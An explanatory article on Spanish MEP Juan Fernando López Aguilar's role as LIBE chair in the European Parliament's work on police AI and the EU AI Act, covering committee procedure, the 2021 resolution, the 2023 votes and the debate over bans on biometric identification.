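# Juan Fernando López Aguilar on fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

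## López Aguilar's career and the powers of a committee chair

Juan Fernando López Aguilar is a Spanish constitutional lawyer and a Socialist Member of the European Parliament (MEP). From 2019 to 2024 he chaired the Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), one of the two committees that wrote the Parliament's version of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the national governments adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It bans some uses of AI, allows others only under conditions such as human oversight, and leaves most unrestricted.

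Some of the hardest arguments over the Act were about whether police may scan people's faces in public places or use software to estimate who will commit a crime. LIBE handles these subjects, and López Aguilar had worked on rights and criminal justice for most of his career. He chaired the committee while it dealt with the Act and spoke about the Act in public, but two other members drafted it. The Act's wording is therefore poor evidence of what he thinks, and his speeches are poor evidence of what the committee decided.

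### From constitutional law to the LIBE chair

López Aguilar was a teenager when Spain moved from the Franco dictatorship to parliamentary democracy. In The Parliament Magazine's *Juan Fernando López Aguilar*, a profile from his time as LIBE chair, he remembers the change as "an opportunity for modernisation and the fulfilment of an intergenerational dream". He earned a doctorate in law at Bologna and became professor of constitutional law at the University of Las Palmas de Gran Canaria, the post given for him in *La democracia y sus derechos*, a Spanish book to which he contributed. The magazine instead says he taught at Granada for 30 years. From 1999 he also held a Jean Monnet chair, an EU-backed teaching post, in European law and integration, according to *El Camino de la Democracia*, a course programme from the Polytechnic University of Cartagena.

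He was Spain's justice minister from 2004 to February 2007, in José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero's first government. Two rights laws stand out from his tenure. Organic Law 1/2004, of December 2004, combined criminal penalties for violence against women with support for victims and created specialised courts. Law 13/2005 changed the Civil Code to let same-sex couples marry. ARN Culture & Pride's *Juan F. López Aguilar* recounts that he had promised this change to the national federation of gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender groups. The biography treats the promise as fulfilled in April 2005, when the lower house first approved the bill; the law took effect in July.

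In 2009 he headed the Spanish Socialists' list for the European elections, won a seat and became chair of LIBE, which he led until 2014. He returned to the chair in July 2019. Five years later, the committee replaced him with Javier Zarzalejos of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Agence Europe reported in *Spain’s Javier Zarzalejos succeeds his compatriot Juan Fernando López Aguilar as head*. López Aguilar stayed on LIBE as an ordinary member, and his page on the Socialist group's (S&D) website, *López Aguilar Juan Fernando*, also lists him as the group's coordinator on constitutional affairs.

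During his second spell as chair he was also rapporteur on two prominent files, which meant that he drafted the committee's text and led its negotiation. In 2020 he wrote the Parliament's report on the rule of law in Poland, which criticised the Polish government over the courts and the rights of minorities. The report was part of the procedure under Article 7 of the EU Treaty, which allows the other governments to declare that a member state is at clear risk of seriously breaching the Union's values. Conservatives resented the report, and a commentary on Kurier.plus called it the best proof that the Article 7 procedure had become a tool of political pressure.

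The other file, in 2021, was the EU COVID certificate, which travellers could use to show a vaccination, a negative test or a past infection. He had to weigh free movement against public health and decide how much medical information a border guard needs to see. He drafted Parliament's position on both files, but on the AI Act he only chaired the committee work, and he shared that role.

### What LIBE covers and what the Charter protects

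The European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023) list each committee's subjects in an annex. LIBE's list begins with the protection of fundamental rights within the Union. It also includes the protection of personal data, measures against discrimination other than those concerning sex or the workplace, asylum, borders, and cooperation between police forces and between criminal courts. The same members therefore legislate on both police powers and the rights that limit them, and a dispute over face recognition involves both.

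The main EU source of those rights is the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, the Union's bill of rights. The EU institutions proclaimed it in 2000, and it became binding in December 2009, a few months into López Aguilar's first term as chair. It always binds the EU institutions, and it binds member states when they apply EU law. Once an EU regulation governs how police forces use face recognition, the Charter binds those forces when they apply the regulation.

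Four of its articles matter most for AI.

- Article 7 protects private and family life, home and communications. A camera network that can put a name to every passer-by touches this right even if nobody ever looks at the results.
- Article 8 protects personal data. Whoever processes such data must do so fairly, for a specified purpose, and with the person's consent or another basis in law. People may see the data held on them and have mistakes corrected, and an independent authority must supervise.
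- Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. It comes into play when a system makes more mistakes with one group's faces, or learns from police records that already over-represent one neighbourhood.
- Article 47 gives anyone whose rights under EU law someone has violated an effective remedy before a tribunal, and a fair hearing. That is hard to use for a person who never learns that software singled them out, or who cannot find out why.

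Article 52 of the Charter lets the legislature restrict rights such as privacy and data protection if it does so by law, leaves the essence of the right intact, and goes no further than a legitimate aim requires. Much of the argument about police AI is about whether its uses can meet that test. People who want a complete ban on a technique usually think that no police use of it could, or that no safeguard would work in practice, while those who want exceptions think that some uses could, such as a search for a missing child with a judge's approval.

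### How the Parliament makes a law

MEPs reformed the Parliament's rules on 10 April 2024, according to its research service (EPRS, 2024). They had already held their final vote on the AI Act, so the May 2023 edition of the rules is the relevant one for the negotiations and that vote.

A law starts as a proposal from the Commission. The Parliament's president refers it to the committee responsible for the subject. If two committees claim it, the decision goes to the Conference of Presidents, which consists of the president and the leaders of the political groups.

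The committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur. Each political group may name a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file for the group and looks for compromises. The rapporteur writes a draft report. For a law, this consists mostly of amendments to the Commission's text. Other members propose their own amendments, and the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs merge what they can. The committee then votes.

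Committee members normally vote on amendments by a show of hands, unless the chair opts for an electronic vote or enough members ask for a roll call. They vote on the report as a whole by roll call, and the report must show how each of them voted. The final vote of a member like López Aguilar is therefore on record, but his votes on single amendments may not be.

The Parliament next needs a negotiating mandate, which is the amended version of the proposal that its team takes into talks with the governments. A committee can open talks based on its own report if a majority of its members agrees. Its decision goes to the plenary, the full assembly, where a tenth of MEPs can force a vote on it. Alternatively, the plenary votes on the amendments itself and sends the file back to the committee for negotiation, as it did with the AI Act in June 2023.

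The talks take place in trilogues, closed meetings between the Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which is made up of member states' ministers. Each member of the Parliament's team should have the documents 48 hours ahead, or 24 in urgent cases. If the negotiators reach a provisional agreement, the committee accepts or rejects it in a single vote. The plenary then does the same, unless it decides to vote on amendments. The law is adopted once the Council approves the same wording. If the two sides cannot agree, the procedure continues with a second reading and, if necessary, a conciliation committee, neither of which the AI Act needed.

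### Two committees with one text

Normally one committee is in charge and others send opinions, whose amendments the lead committee may vote down. The AI Act did not fit this arrangement well because it covered the subjects of two committees. The Commission had designed it largely as a product-safety law, with technical standards and conformity checks before a system goes on sale. Such laws fall to the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), whose subjects include the free movement of goods and the harmonisation of technical standards. But the proposal also had rules on face recognition by the police and on AI in migration and the courts, which fall to LIBE.

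Rule 58 provides a joint committee procedure for such cases. The Conference of Presidents may order it if the matter falls inseparably within the remit of several committees and is of major importance. The committees' rapporteurs then write a single draft report, which the members examine and vote on in joint meetings, with the committee chairs presiding jointly. At every stage, the committees can use the rights of a lead committee only together.

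The group leaders chose this procedure for the AI Act in late 2021. IMCO's rapporteur was Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, and LIBE's was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. López Aguilar shared the chair with Anna Cavazzini, a German Green who led IMCO. The arrangement gave LIBE's members an equal say in the whole text, including the parts about products, but prevented LIBE from adopting its own position on the Act. The report adopted in the joint vote belongs to both committees.

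### What a chair may do

A committee elects its chair from among its full members at the start of the five-year term and again halfway through, so a chair who serves all five years has won two elections.

Most of the chair's powers are procedural. The chair convenes meetings, proposes the agenda and suggests which procedure the committee should follow for a new proposal. The chair can also propose a deadline for the rapporteur's draft, calls the groups' coordinators together to prepare decisions and, on the committee's behalf, invites the Commission and the Council to speak. The committee itself adopts the agenda, and it can overturn what the coordinators recommend.

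On 25 October 2023, López Aguilar opened a LIBE meeting, according to the European Parliament's *Zápis ze schůze* (2023), the Czech version of the minutes. The committee first changed its draft agenda, among other things postponing a vote on a draft report about preventing and combating child sexual abuse. Such delays can matter a great deal to a law, and a chair has a hand in them, though the minutes do not show who asked for this one.

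The rapporteur writes the report, is responsible for its explanatory statement and presents it to the plenary on the committee's behalf. The chair can strike out the explanatory statement if it contradicts what the committee adopted, but cannot rewrite the amendments. The one exception is a simplified procedure for uncontroversial proposals, in which the chair may draft a set of amendments that pass unless enough members object. The AI Act was too controversial for this procedure.

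In trilogues, under Rule 74, the rapporteur leads the Parliament's negotiating team, while the committee chair, or a vice-chair chosen by the chair, presides over it. The team also includes the shadow rapporteurs of all groups that wish to take part. After each trilogue, the person presiding and the rapporteur report back to the committee. A chair who presides in person therefore knows what the governments asked for and what the Parliament gave up, and can influence the order and pace of the team's discussions. But the presiding role carries no veto over a deal, and the mandate comes from the Parliament's vote.

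A committee chair can vote and table amendments like any other member. Under Rule 2, MEPs are not bound by instructions, so the party line does not establish what López Aguilar thinks. Evidence of his personal position on the AI Act has to come from what he said, signed or voted for. The decisions of the Socialist group or the two committees are at most a hint, and his chairmanship shows only that he was close to the talks.

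### Real-time and post identification

The Parliament and the governments disagreed most about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their face or another bodily feature with a database. The AI Act divides it into categories by timing.

In *real-time* identification, the system captures the face, compares it and finds the match without significant delay. For example, cameras at a railway station entrance might check every traveller against a list of wanted people and alert an officer while the person is still in the hall. The definition also covers short delays, so that the police cannot avoid the stricter rules by holding the images for a minute before running the search.

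*Post* identification happens later, on recordings. For example, after a shop theft, an officer compares a still from last week's security video with a database of police photographs. Unlocking a phone with one's own face only checks whether the user is the person they claim to be, so it is neither kind of identification.

Live scanning checks everyone who walks past, nearly all of them under no suspicion, and a false match can lead the police to stop someone on the spot. A later search usually starts from a particular incident, so it is easier to defend as proportionate. But with enough stored footage, it can also reconstruct where one person went for weeks, whom they met and which demonstrations they joined, and the people in the recordings have no way of noticing.

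## The 2021 resolution on AI in policing and criminal justice

LIBE took up police AI more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. It held a hearing on AI in criminal law on 20 February 2020, seven months after López Aguilar returned as chair, and that month it also sent a delegation to the United States. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, then drafted the committee's first full position as rapporteur. The plenary adopted it in October 2021 as the European Parliament's resolution *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021).

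It was a non-binding own-initiative report, written by the committee without a Commission proposal to amend. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament votes in favor of banning the use of facial recognition* (2021), the Commission had three months to propose a law along these lines or explain why it would not. The AI Act proposal was already before the Parliament, so the resolution mattered mainly as a sign of what MEPs would demand in that negotiation.

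### From the US visit to the committee vote

The American visit most clearly influenced the passage on predictive policing, the use of software to estimate who will offend or where crime will happen. Police departments in New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, told the delegation that they had phased out their programmes, which had proved ineffective and discriminatory, and had turned to community policing. MEPs add in the resolution that crime fell as a result. This claim is weak because crime can fall for many reasons, and in the same paragraph MEPs criticise predictive software for finding correlations without establishing causes. The departments' account is better evidence that they were disappointed with the programmes.

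The resolution does not list who spoke at the hearing or travelled with the delegation, so López Aguilar's part in either is unclear.

Parltrack, a website that collects the Parliament's records, lists 348 amendments on the file, including those to other committees' opinions. Paulic reports in *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities* that LIBE voted 36 to 24, with 6 abstentions, on 29 June 2021. More than a third of those taking part voted against, so the committee López Aguilar chaired was divided.

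### Conditions for every system

The Parliament thought AI could help police fight money laundering, terrorist financing and the sexual abuse of children online, and it praised search tools that help courts manage case law. But it wanted the law to treat any police or court AI system that could significantly affect people's lives as high-risk, and it attached conditions to the use of AI.

Under the resolution, a human must take every decision with legal effect and answer for it. MEPs saw that this could become a formality, because an officer who trusts a scientific-looking score may never question it. They therefore asked for training and for authorities to have enough knowledge and confidence to overrule an AI system. For courts, they called for a ban on AI that even proposes judicial decisions.

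The resolution called for police and courts to buy only systems whose algorithms they and independent auditors could inspect. This would exclude products that a vendor keeps closed as a trade secret. The request for open-source software was weaker, recommending it "where possible". Before using a system, an authority would have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, with civil society taking part. Once the system was running, an independent body would audit it periodically and enter the results in a public register. MEPs also wanted the police to disclose how often their tools flag the wrong person or miss the right one.

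### Permanent bans and the moratorium

Some practices the Parliament wanted to end altogether, whatever the safeguards. On face recognition it was less absolute.

| Practice | What the Parliament asked for |
|---|---|
| AI that proposes judicial decisions | A ban |
| Automated recognition of gait, voice, fingerprints, DNA and similar signals in public places | A permanent prohibition |
| Police use of private face databases | A ban |
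| Large-scale scoring of citizens | A ban |
| Biometric processing by police that leads to mass surveillance in public places | A ban, and no more EU money for research likely to result in it |
| Predicting which people will commit crimes | Opposition, without the word "ban" |
| Identifying people by their faces for law enforcement | A moratorium, except to identify victims of crime |

The private database MEPs had in mind was Clearview AI's, which held more than three billion pictures taken from social networks and other websites. The research money had gone to projects such as iBorderCtrl, a "smart lie-detection system" that questioned travellers by webcam before their trip and analysed 38 tiny facial movements. Hungary, Latvia and Greece had tested it.

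The moratorium covered both live scanning and later searches of stored pictures. It would last until technical standards complied fully with fundamental rights, results were free of bias, the law provided strict safeguards and democratic control, and there was empirical evidence that the technology was necessary and proportionate. MEPs set no end date and named nobody to decide when these conditions were met, so it could have lasted indefinitely.

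The headline of Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021) merges two demands. The word "permanent" appears in the resolution's paragraph on gait, voice and other features, while the next paragraph calls for a moratorium on facial recognition. Vitanov also spoke of a moratorium in the statement quoted in PSC Europe's *Parliament votes against the use of AI for biometric surveillance*. The headline still has some basis, because the resolution's separate ban on biometric mass surveillance explicitly includes facial images and has no end date. That ban would probably cover scanning a crowd, but an officer comparing one photograph with a police database would fall only under the moratorium.

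The passage on prediction has a similar ambiguity. MEPs first warned that predictive policing cannot be the *sole* basis for an intervention, which implies that it might be one basis among several. A few lines later they opposed any use of AI to identify likely offenders from past behaviour, group membership, location or similar data. Pingen's *EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing* (2021) reports the first statement, while the Greens/EFA press release *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021) describes a call for a ban. The second statement is stronger, but it targets software that singles out people. It does not seem to cover software that forecasts where burglaries will happen without naming anyone.

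### Why the majority wanted limits

Much of the MEPs' case was that many identification systems disproportionately misidentify ethnic minorities, women, children, older people and LGBTI people. The resolution gives no figures for this. In the plenary debate, Vitanov cited the American Civil Liberties Union's 2019 evidence to the US Congress that error rates were higher for people of colour.

Even a system that treats all groups alike can produce mostly false alarms, because very few of the people it scans are suspects. Suppose cameras check 100,000 passers-by, ten of them on a wanted list, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a hundred. The police get about 1,000 false alerts and at most ten correct ones. About 99 percent of the alerts are wrong, even though the software judged about 99 percent of the faces correctly. The Greens' press release mentions error rates "of up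 to 99%", which is more plausible as a share of alerts than as a share of faces.

MEPs also worried about feedback loops. If the police have patrolled one neighbourhood more heavily than others, their records will contain more offences from there. Software trained on those records sends more patrols to the same streets, where the police record more offences, and the next version of the software is trained on those. MEPs wrote that such training data reflect "ongoing surveillance priorities", so the software's predictions may depend more on past policing than on crime.

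The third reason was that the systems are opaque, which makes it hard for defendants to contest their results in court. The resolution therefore demanded that algorithms be open and that people be told when the police have used AI on them.

These rested on an objection that better software would not remove. The resolution argues that modern criminal law reacts to offences after someone commits them, and does not assume that everyone is dangerous and needs watching. MEPs also asserted a right "not to be identified at all" unless the law requires identification for compelling public interests. An error-free camera network would still violate that right if it identified every passer-by without such a reason.

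### The EPP's case and its three amendments

EPP speakers accepted that police AI was risky but rejected blanket bans. In the debate of 4 October, recorded in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021), Tom Vandenkendelaere of Belgium argued that it was too easy to call for bans and moratoria without considering what police officers face. He wanted to judge each use in its context, with limits on time and place and, where necessary, prior legal authorisation. Javier Zarzalejos, who later succeeded López Aguilar as chair, also preferred guarantees such as a judge's prior approval to absolute bans.

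Ylva Johansson, the home affairs commissioner, largely took their side. She said that police in one German state had seized 3,000 terabytes of data in child abuse investigations in a single year, and that by their estimate one officer would need more than 2,000 years to review it. She also said Dutch police had caught the suspected killers of the journalist Peter R. de Vries within an hour, using a fragment of a number plate and modern camera systems. These are good arguments for police technology in general, but they have little bearing on what the resolution would have stopped. It did not ask for a ban on number-plate recognition or on sorting seized files, and its moratorium exempted the identification of victims.

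Fabienne Keller, a French liberal, credited face recognition with helping investigators to identify, find and arrest suspects after the Paris attacks of November 2015. The moratorium would have ruled out this use, since it made an exception for identifying victims but not suspects. Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak conservative, questioned the resolution's treatment of automated decisions. He wanted to compare human and algorithmic decisions honestly and choose whichever worked better, and he cited New Jersey's reform of pre-trial detention as a success. The majority replied partly on principle, arguing that somebody has to be accountable for a decision, however accurate the software.

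The EPP tabled three amendments, whose wording appears in Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police* (2021).

- On predictive policing, it would have replaced the opposition with a call for "the utmost caution" and for safeguards against bias.
- It would have dropped the moratorium on face recognition in favour of better technical standards and stronger democratic oversight.
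- On mass surveillance, it would have limited the end of funding to projects that break EU or national law. It would also have allowed AI-enabled mass surveillance where "strictly necessary for very specific objectives", with a judge's prior approval and strict limits on place and time.

The third amendment addressed the central point of the dispute. Under the resolution, mass surveillance fails the test of necessity and proportionality "by definition", so no judge's order could make it lawful. The EPP thought some cases could pass. The majority never defined mass surveillance, which left it unclear whether the term covered a live search for one missing child, which has a narrow purpose but requires cameras to scan everybody who walks past. Tomislav Sokol, a Croatian EPP member, wanted to allow such searches, along with searches to prevent an imminent terrorist attack or find suspects in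 serious crimes.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and 39 other organisations urged MEPs to reject the amendments. They wrote that the changes would open the way to discriminatory policing and undermine the presumption of innocence. MEPs voted all three down on 5 October, the day after the debate.

### The plenary vote and López Aguilar

The Parliament announced the final result on 6 October: 377 votes for the resolution, 248 against and 62 abstentions. *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* (Rogal, 2021) reports that the EPP voted against with seven exceptions, while the Socialists, the liberal Renew Europe group and the Greens voted in favour without exception.

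Judging by how his group voted, López Aguilar almost certainly voted for the resolution if he took part, but the group's vote does not show his reasons. He did not speak in the debate or add a written statement to it. Vitanov presented the report, and Brando Benifei spoke for the Socialist group. The Spanish Socialist who spoke was Ibán García del Blanco, who praised the report for balancing the protection of rights with the use of the technology.

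The two members who would soon lead the Parliament's work on the AI Act both took positions on police use of AI. Benifei wanted to delete every exception to the Commission's proposed ban on live biometric identification by the police in public places. Dragoș Tudorache also opposed mass surveillance, but he wanted the police to have "the best tools" and thought AI might reduce bias. López Aguilar's only known role in the resolution, apart from any vote he cast, was as chair of the committee that produced it.

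### The Europol criticism

Later that month EDRi accused most of LIBE of forgetting its own position. On 21 October the Parliament was due to vote on a Commission proposal to widen the powers of Europol, the EU's police agency. In EDRi's *MEPs poised to vote blank cheque for Europol using AI tools* (2021), Chloé Berthélémy noted that Europol already held data on about 250,000 suspects of serious crime and terrorism. The reform would let the agency develop AI to analyse its data and supply national forces with profiling and automated decision-making tools, apparently under looser rules and limited oversight. Much of the data would come from the national police forces whose biased records LIBE had just warned about.

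If EDRi described the reform correctly, it was hard to reconcile with the resolution's demands for independent audits and explainable systems, which applied to law enforcement generally. It is less clear whether the reform conflicted with the resolution's bans. Europol mostly analyses data that others have collected and does not run cameras in the street, so the ban on biometric mass surveillance in public places would rarely affect it. Using profiling tools to pick out likely offenders would conflict more clearly, because the Parliament had opposed such tools two weeks earlier.

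There is no known reply from López Aguilar to this criticism. Johansson had argued for such analysis in the debate on Vitanov's report. She said police had captured hundreds of millions of criminals' messages in operations including EncroChat and Sky ECC, and warned that delays in reading them could cost lives. Berthélémy cited the same two investigations as evidence that Europol already played a large part in processing seized communications. The wider mandate became law in June 2022 as Regulation (EU) 2022/991.

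## The joint committee votes and the Parliament's position, 2022 to June 2023

In April 2021 the Commission proposed banning police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police could use it to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children, or to try to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life. They could also use it to look for people suspected of any of 32 listed types of offence, from murder to fraud, if the national maximum sentence was at least three years in prison. A judge or an independent authority would have to approve each use beforehand, except in urgent cases.

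The ban did not apply to private companies or to "post" identification, which searches recordings after the fact. The Commission classed post identification as high-risk, so police could use it if the system met the requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission's other bans covered manipulative techniques, exploiting people's vulnerabilities and social scoring by public authorities.

### From 3,000 amendments to one text

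The joint rapporteurs, Brando Benifei for IMCO and Dragoș Tudorache for LIBE, presented their draft on 11 May 2022. It used the broadest possible definition of an AI system and lengthened the list of high-risk uses, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. Members tabled some 3,000 amendments, which the committees debated on 30 June. In Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*, Benifei calls for an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before anyone uses a high-risk system, a step missing from the Commission's proposal. Axel Voss of the EPP wanted to exclude some simple algorithms from the definition of AI, while the Socialist Petar Vitanov wanted the definition to be as wide as possible.

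López Aguilar did not chair that debate. The European Parliament's *Zápisnica* (2022), the Slovak version of the minutes, names vice-chairs Andrus Ansip for IMCO and Maite Pagazaurtundúa for LIBE.

López Aguilar presided with IMCO's chair, Anna Cavazzini, on 26 October 2022, when the committees considered compromise amendments. A compromise amendment replaces a set of competing proposals with one wording, and the originals lapse if the committee adopts it. Committees can thus reduce thousands of amendments to a text that members can vote on in a morning. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022) show that both chairs made opening remarks, that a Commission official and eight members spoke, and that López Aguilar thanked them and closed the debate after about 45 minutes. The minutes do not record what he said in his opening remarks.

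Most of the bargaining took place elsewhere, between the rapporteurs and the groups' negotiators. Kim Van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the Greens, later said it took a year and a half and hundreds of hours. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* reports that by spring 2023 the negotiators had agreed to align the definition of AI with the OECD's. They missed their target of a committee vote on 26 April, but then reached a deal. An MEP quoted in Digital Watch's *European Parliament moves closer to adoption of AI Act* said all groups would have to support it "without the possibility of tabling alternative amendments". The EPP's critics soon accused it of breaking this promise.

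### The vote of 11 May 2023

The committees adopted the text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists only 83 names in favour. They include López Aguilar, the 22 other Socialists who voted, and 26 of the 29 EPP members. Four of the seven votes against came from The Left, which thought the text was too weak.

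López Aguilar and Cavazzini would normally have presided together under the joint procedure, but the roll-call record does not list who chaired. No statement by López Aguilar from that day is known.

The committees held a separate vote on the ban on biometric identification, which the EPP opposed. The rapporteurs had expected a close result, but the ban passed by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. Fewer than 36 EPP members took part in the final vote, so some members of other groups probably had doubts about the ban too. The roll-call record covers only the final vote, so how López Aguilar voted on the ban is unknown.

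The committees widened the Commission's ban on real-time identification and added five others.

| Use of AI | Commission, April 2021 | Committees, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification in public places | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Ban for everyone, without exceptions |
| Post identification | Allowed as high-risk | Ban, except for law enforcement, to prosecute serious crimes, after a judge's authorisation |
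| Sorting people biometrically by sensitive traits such as ethnicity, religion or political orientation | Generally allowed if people knew about it | Ban |
| Predictive policing based on profiling, location or past offences | Allowed as high-risk | Ban |
| Emotion recognition | Allowed, as high-risk for police and border authorities | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education |
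| Indiscriminate collection of faces from social media or security cameras for recognition databases | No specific rule | Ban |

The exception for post identification was narrow. After a bombing at a railway station, detectives with a judge's authorisation could have compared faces in the station's recordings with a database, but they could not have set the live cameras to look for the suspect the next morning. A shopping centre could have done neither, and police investigating a minor theft could not have searched the recordings this way.

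### López Aguilar's speech of 13 June

The plenary debated the text a month later. Vitanov spoke for the Socialist group. López Aguilar spoke near the end, in the "catch the eye" round, when the president calls on members who have asked to speak during the debate. His three-paragraph speech appears in Spanish in the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023).

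López Aguilar began by telling Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, that the Parliament was approving "nada menos que una ley europea de inteligencia artificial" (no less than a European law on artificial intelligence), one of the great goals of the parliamentary term. The vote the next day was only on the negotiating mandate.

He continued that AI "nos va a acechar el resto de nuestras vidas" (is going to stalk us for the rest of our lives). He said LIBE had aimed in its report to make AI compatible with the Charter, not only ethically but "desde el punto de vista jurídico y normativo" (from a legal and regulatory point of view). It had therefore prohibited certain uses, such as "la inteligencia predictiva, policial y judicial" (predictive intelligence in policing and the courts) and "el reconocimiento biométrico indiscriminado y ex ante a la comisión de ningún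 delito" (indiscriminate biometric recognition before the commission of any crime). He also named discriminatory uses, which he called incompatible with the equality and non-discrimination that the Charter guarantees.

He said the law would put the EU at the forefront of an unstoppable technology, but conceded at the end that "la norma llegará siempre un poco tarde" (the rules will always arrive a little late), given how fast AI was likely to develop. Even so, he thought the law showed the world that the EU was determined to "controlar la agenda de la inteligencia artificial" (control the agenda of artificial intelligence).

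Much of this is a chair's account of his committee's work, and it slightly overstates LIBE's role by crediting it with a report written jointly with IMCO. But he described the aim fairly. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), which summarises the joint report, also lists the Charter among the foundations MEPs wanted for the rules.

His contrast between ethics and law matters because the EU had started with ethical guidelines for AI, which companies and authorities could ignore without penalty. The committees' text gave people a right to complain about an AI system and to receive an explanation when a high-risk system played a part in a decision that significantly affected them. Authorities and companies would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such systems. López Aguilar mentioned none of these provisions and illustrated his point only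 with bans.

His phrase about biometric recognition is narrower than the ban he was describing. The text prohibited all real-time identification in public places, including a live search for a named murderer, which would happen after the crime and might not count as indiscriminate. López Aguilar may have been summarising the ban, and he introduced his list with "por ejemplo" (for example). He did not mention the EPP's amendments or say whether a judge should be able to authorise live searches. The speech shows that he opposed scanning crowds when no crime has happened, but not whether he would have accepted exceptions.

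The reference to courts is also imprecise. The ban on crime prediction covered estimates of whether someone will reoffend, which some courts outside the EU use to decide on bail or parole. But AI that helps judges research and apply the law remained legal as a high-risk use, although the 2021 resolution had called for a ban on AI that proposes judicial decisions.

He could have cited the text itself to support his remark about late rules. The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed and included no specific rules for such models. MEPs had to add them during the negotiations, and Tudorache admitted in the same debate that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm". Under the new rules, developers of foundation models, which can be adapted to many tasks, would have to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, or face fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide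 turnover. Developers of generative models would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material used for training.

### The EPP's case for exceptions

The main dispute in the debate was over an EPP amendment that would have restored exceptions much like the Commission's. Jeroen Lenaers of the Netherlands defended the amendment by citing missing children. He said that 76 percent of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours, so police need every available tool immediately. The figure is a good argument for speed, but it does not show how often live face recognition would find a child in time, and Lenaers offered no evidence on that.

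Andreas Schwab, a German member, argued that the Parliament should respect the national experience of countries with a history of terrorism. He wanted total live surveillance to remain illegal and said his group sought only two exceptions, for missing children and terrorism. His colleagues Lenaers and Geoffroy Didier of France described a third. Lenaers mentioned serious criminals, and Didier spoke of arresting people for offences that carry at least three years in prison.

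This third exception would have changed the ban most, because police in any large city are always looking for somebody suspected of a serious offence, while missing children and terrorist threats arise only occasionally. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Greens/EFA group, objected that thousands of people are wanted under judges' orders at any time. If each order could justify a live search, the cameras might never have to stop. Supporters of the exceptions relied on limits to prevent this. The Polish EPP member Krzysztof Hetman wanted an independent court to decide every case, and Tom Vandenkendelaere repeated his 2021 call for limits on time and place.

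Javier Zarzalejos complained that opponents kept bringing up China to silence discussion. He said the debate was about specific exceptions in European states under the rule of law, not about China or Russia. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, had asked Schwab about people whom Russian police had dragged out of the metro after cameras recognised them. Lagodinsky said those arrests also had a basis in criminal law, and he feared a slippery slope. Zarzalejos was right that a court order in Spain offers more protection than one in Russia. But the comparison also raises the question of what a less scrupulous government could do with cameras that a democratic one had installed.

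Vitanov replied for the Socialists that the EPP's amendments would make the bans "meaningless". He described a Pentagon system for detecting people that eight soldiers had fooled by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes or dressing up as a tree. He concluded that those who want to hide from AI will find a way and the innocent will suffer. But that system detected people rather than recognising faces, and the example doesn't address the case of a missing child, who is not trying to fool a camera. He made a stronger argument that a system that makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups will do so in a democracy too.

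Benifei said there was no proof that such cameras made people safer, while the risks of abuse, discrimination and error were proven. At the end of the debate he added that the committees' text already let police act "when the worst happens", because they could search recordings after a crime under a judge's control. This addresses part of the EPP's case, since police could often trace a fugitive or a kidnapper that way, but searching recordings after a crime would not help them spot a known terrorist on the way to an attack.

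The sides also argued over whether the EPP was keeping its word. Lagodinsky asked Schwab whether he thought it right to stab his own group's negotiators in the back. Schwab answered that many members had wanted these two exceptions from the start and that the group had already requested a separate vote in committee. The group had made that request, but asking for a separate vote on an agreed ban is a smaller step than proposing a new amendment to weaken it, so his reply did not fully answer the complaint.

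The disagreement was not strictly between left and right. Rob Rooken, a Dutch conservative, opposed both live and after-the-fact biometric identification in public because he expected any exception to grow. The Estonian liberal Ansip wanted courts to be able to allow live face recognition for especially serious crimes.

### The mandate of 14 June and its critics

The plenary rejected the EPP's amendment the next day and kept the ban. It then adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). Tudorache announces in the record of the vote, the European Parliament's *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), that negotiations will start the same night. His team had a large majority behind it, but both the Commission and the national governments opposed the biometric ban. They wanted to allow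 live identification in specific cases with a judge's approval, according to Crónica Económica's *El Parlamento Europeo aprueba la primera normativa de IA*.

Rights groups were mostly pleased. In *Big wins, but gaps remain*, a statement after the committee vote, the digital rights organisation Access Now had welcomed the biometric bans, the impact assessments and a public register of the high-risk systems authorities use. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties expected the ban to hinder the Irish government's plan to give the police face recognition (Connolly, 2023, *ICCL welcomes AI Act vote in European Parliament*).

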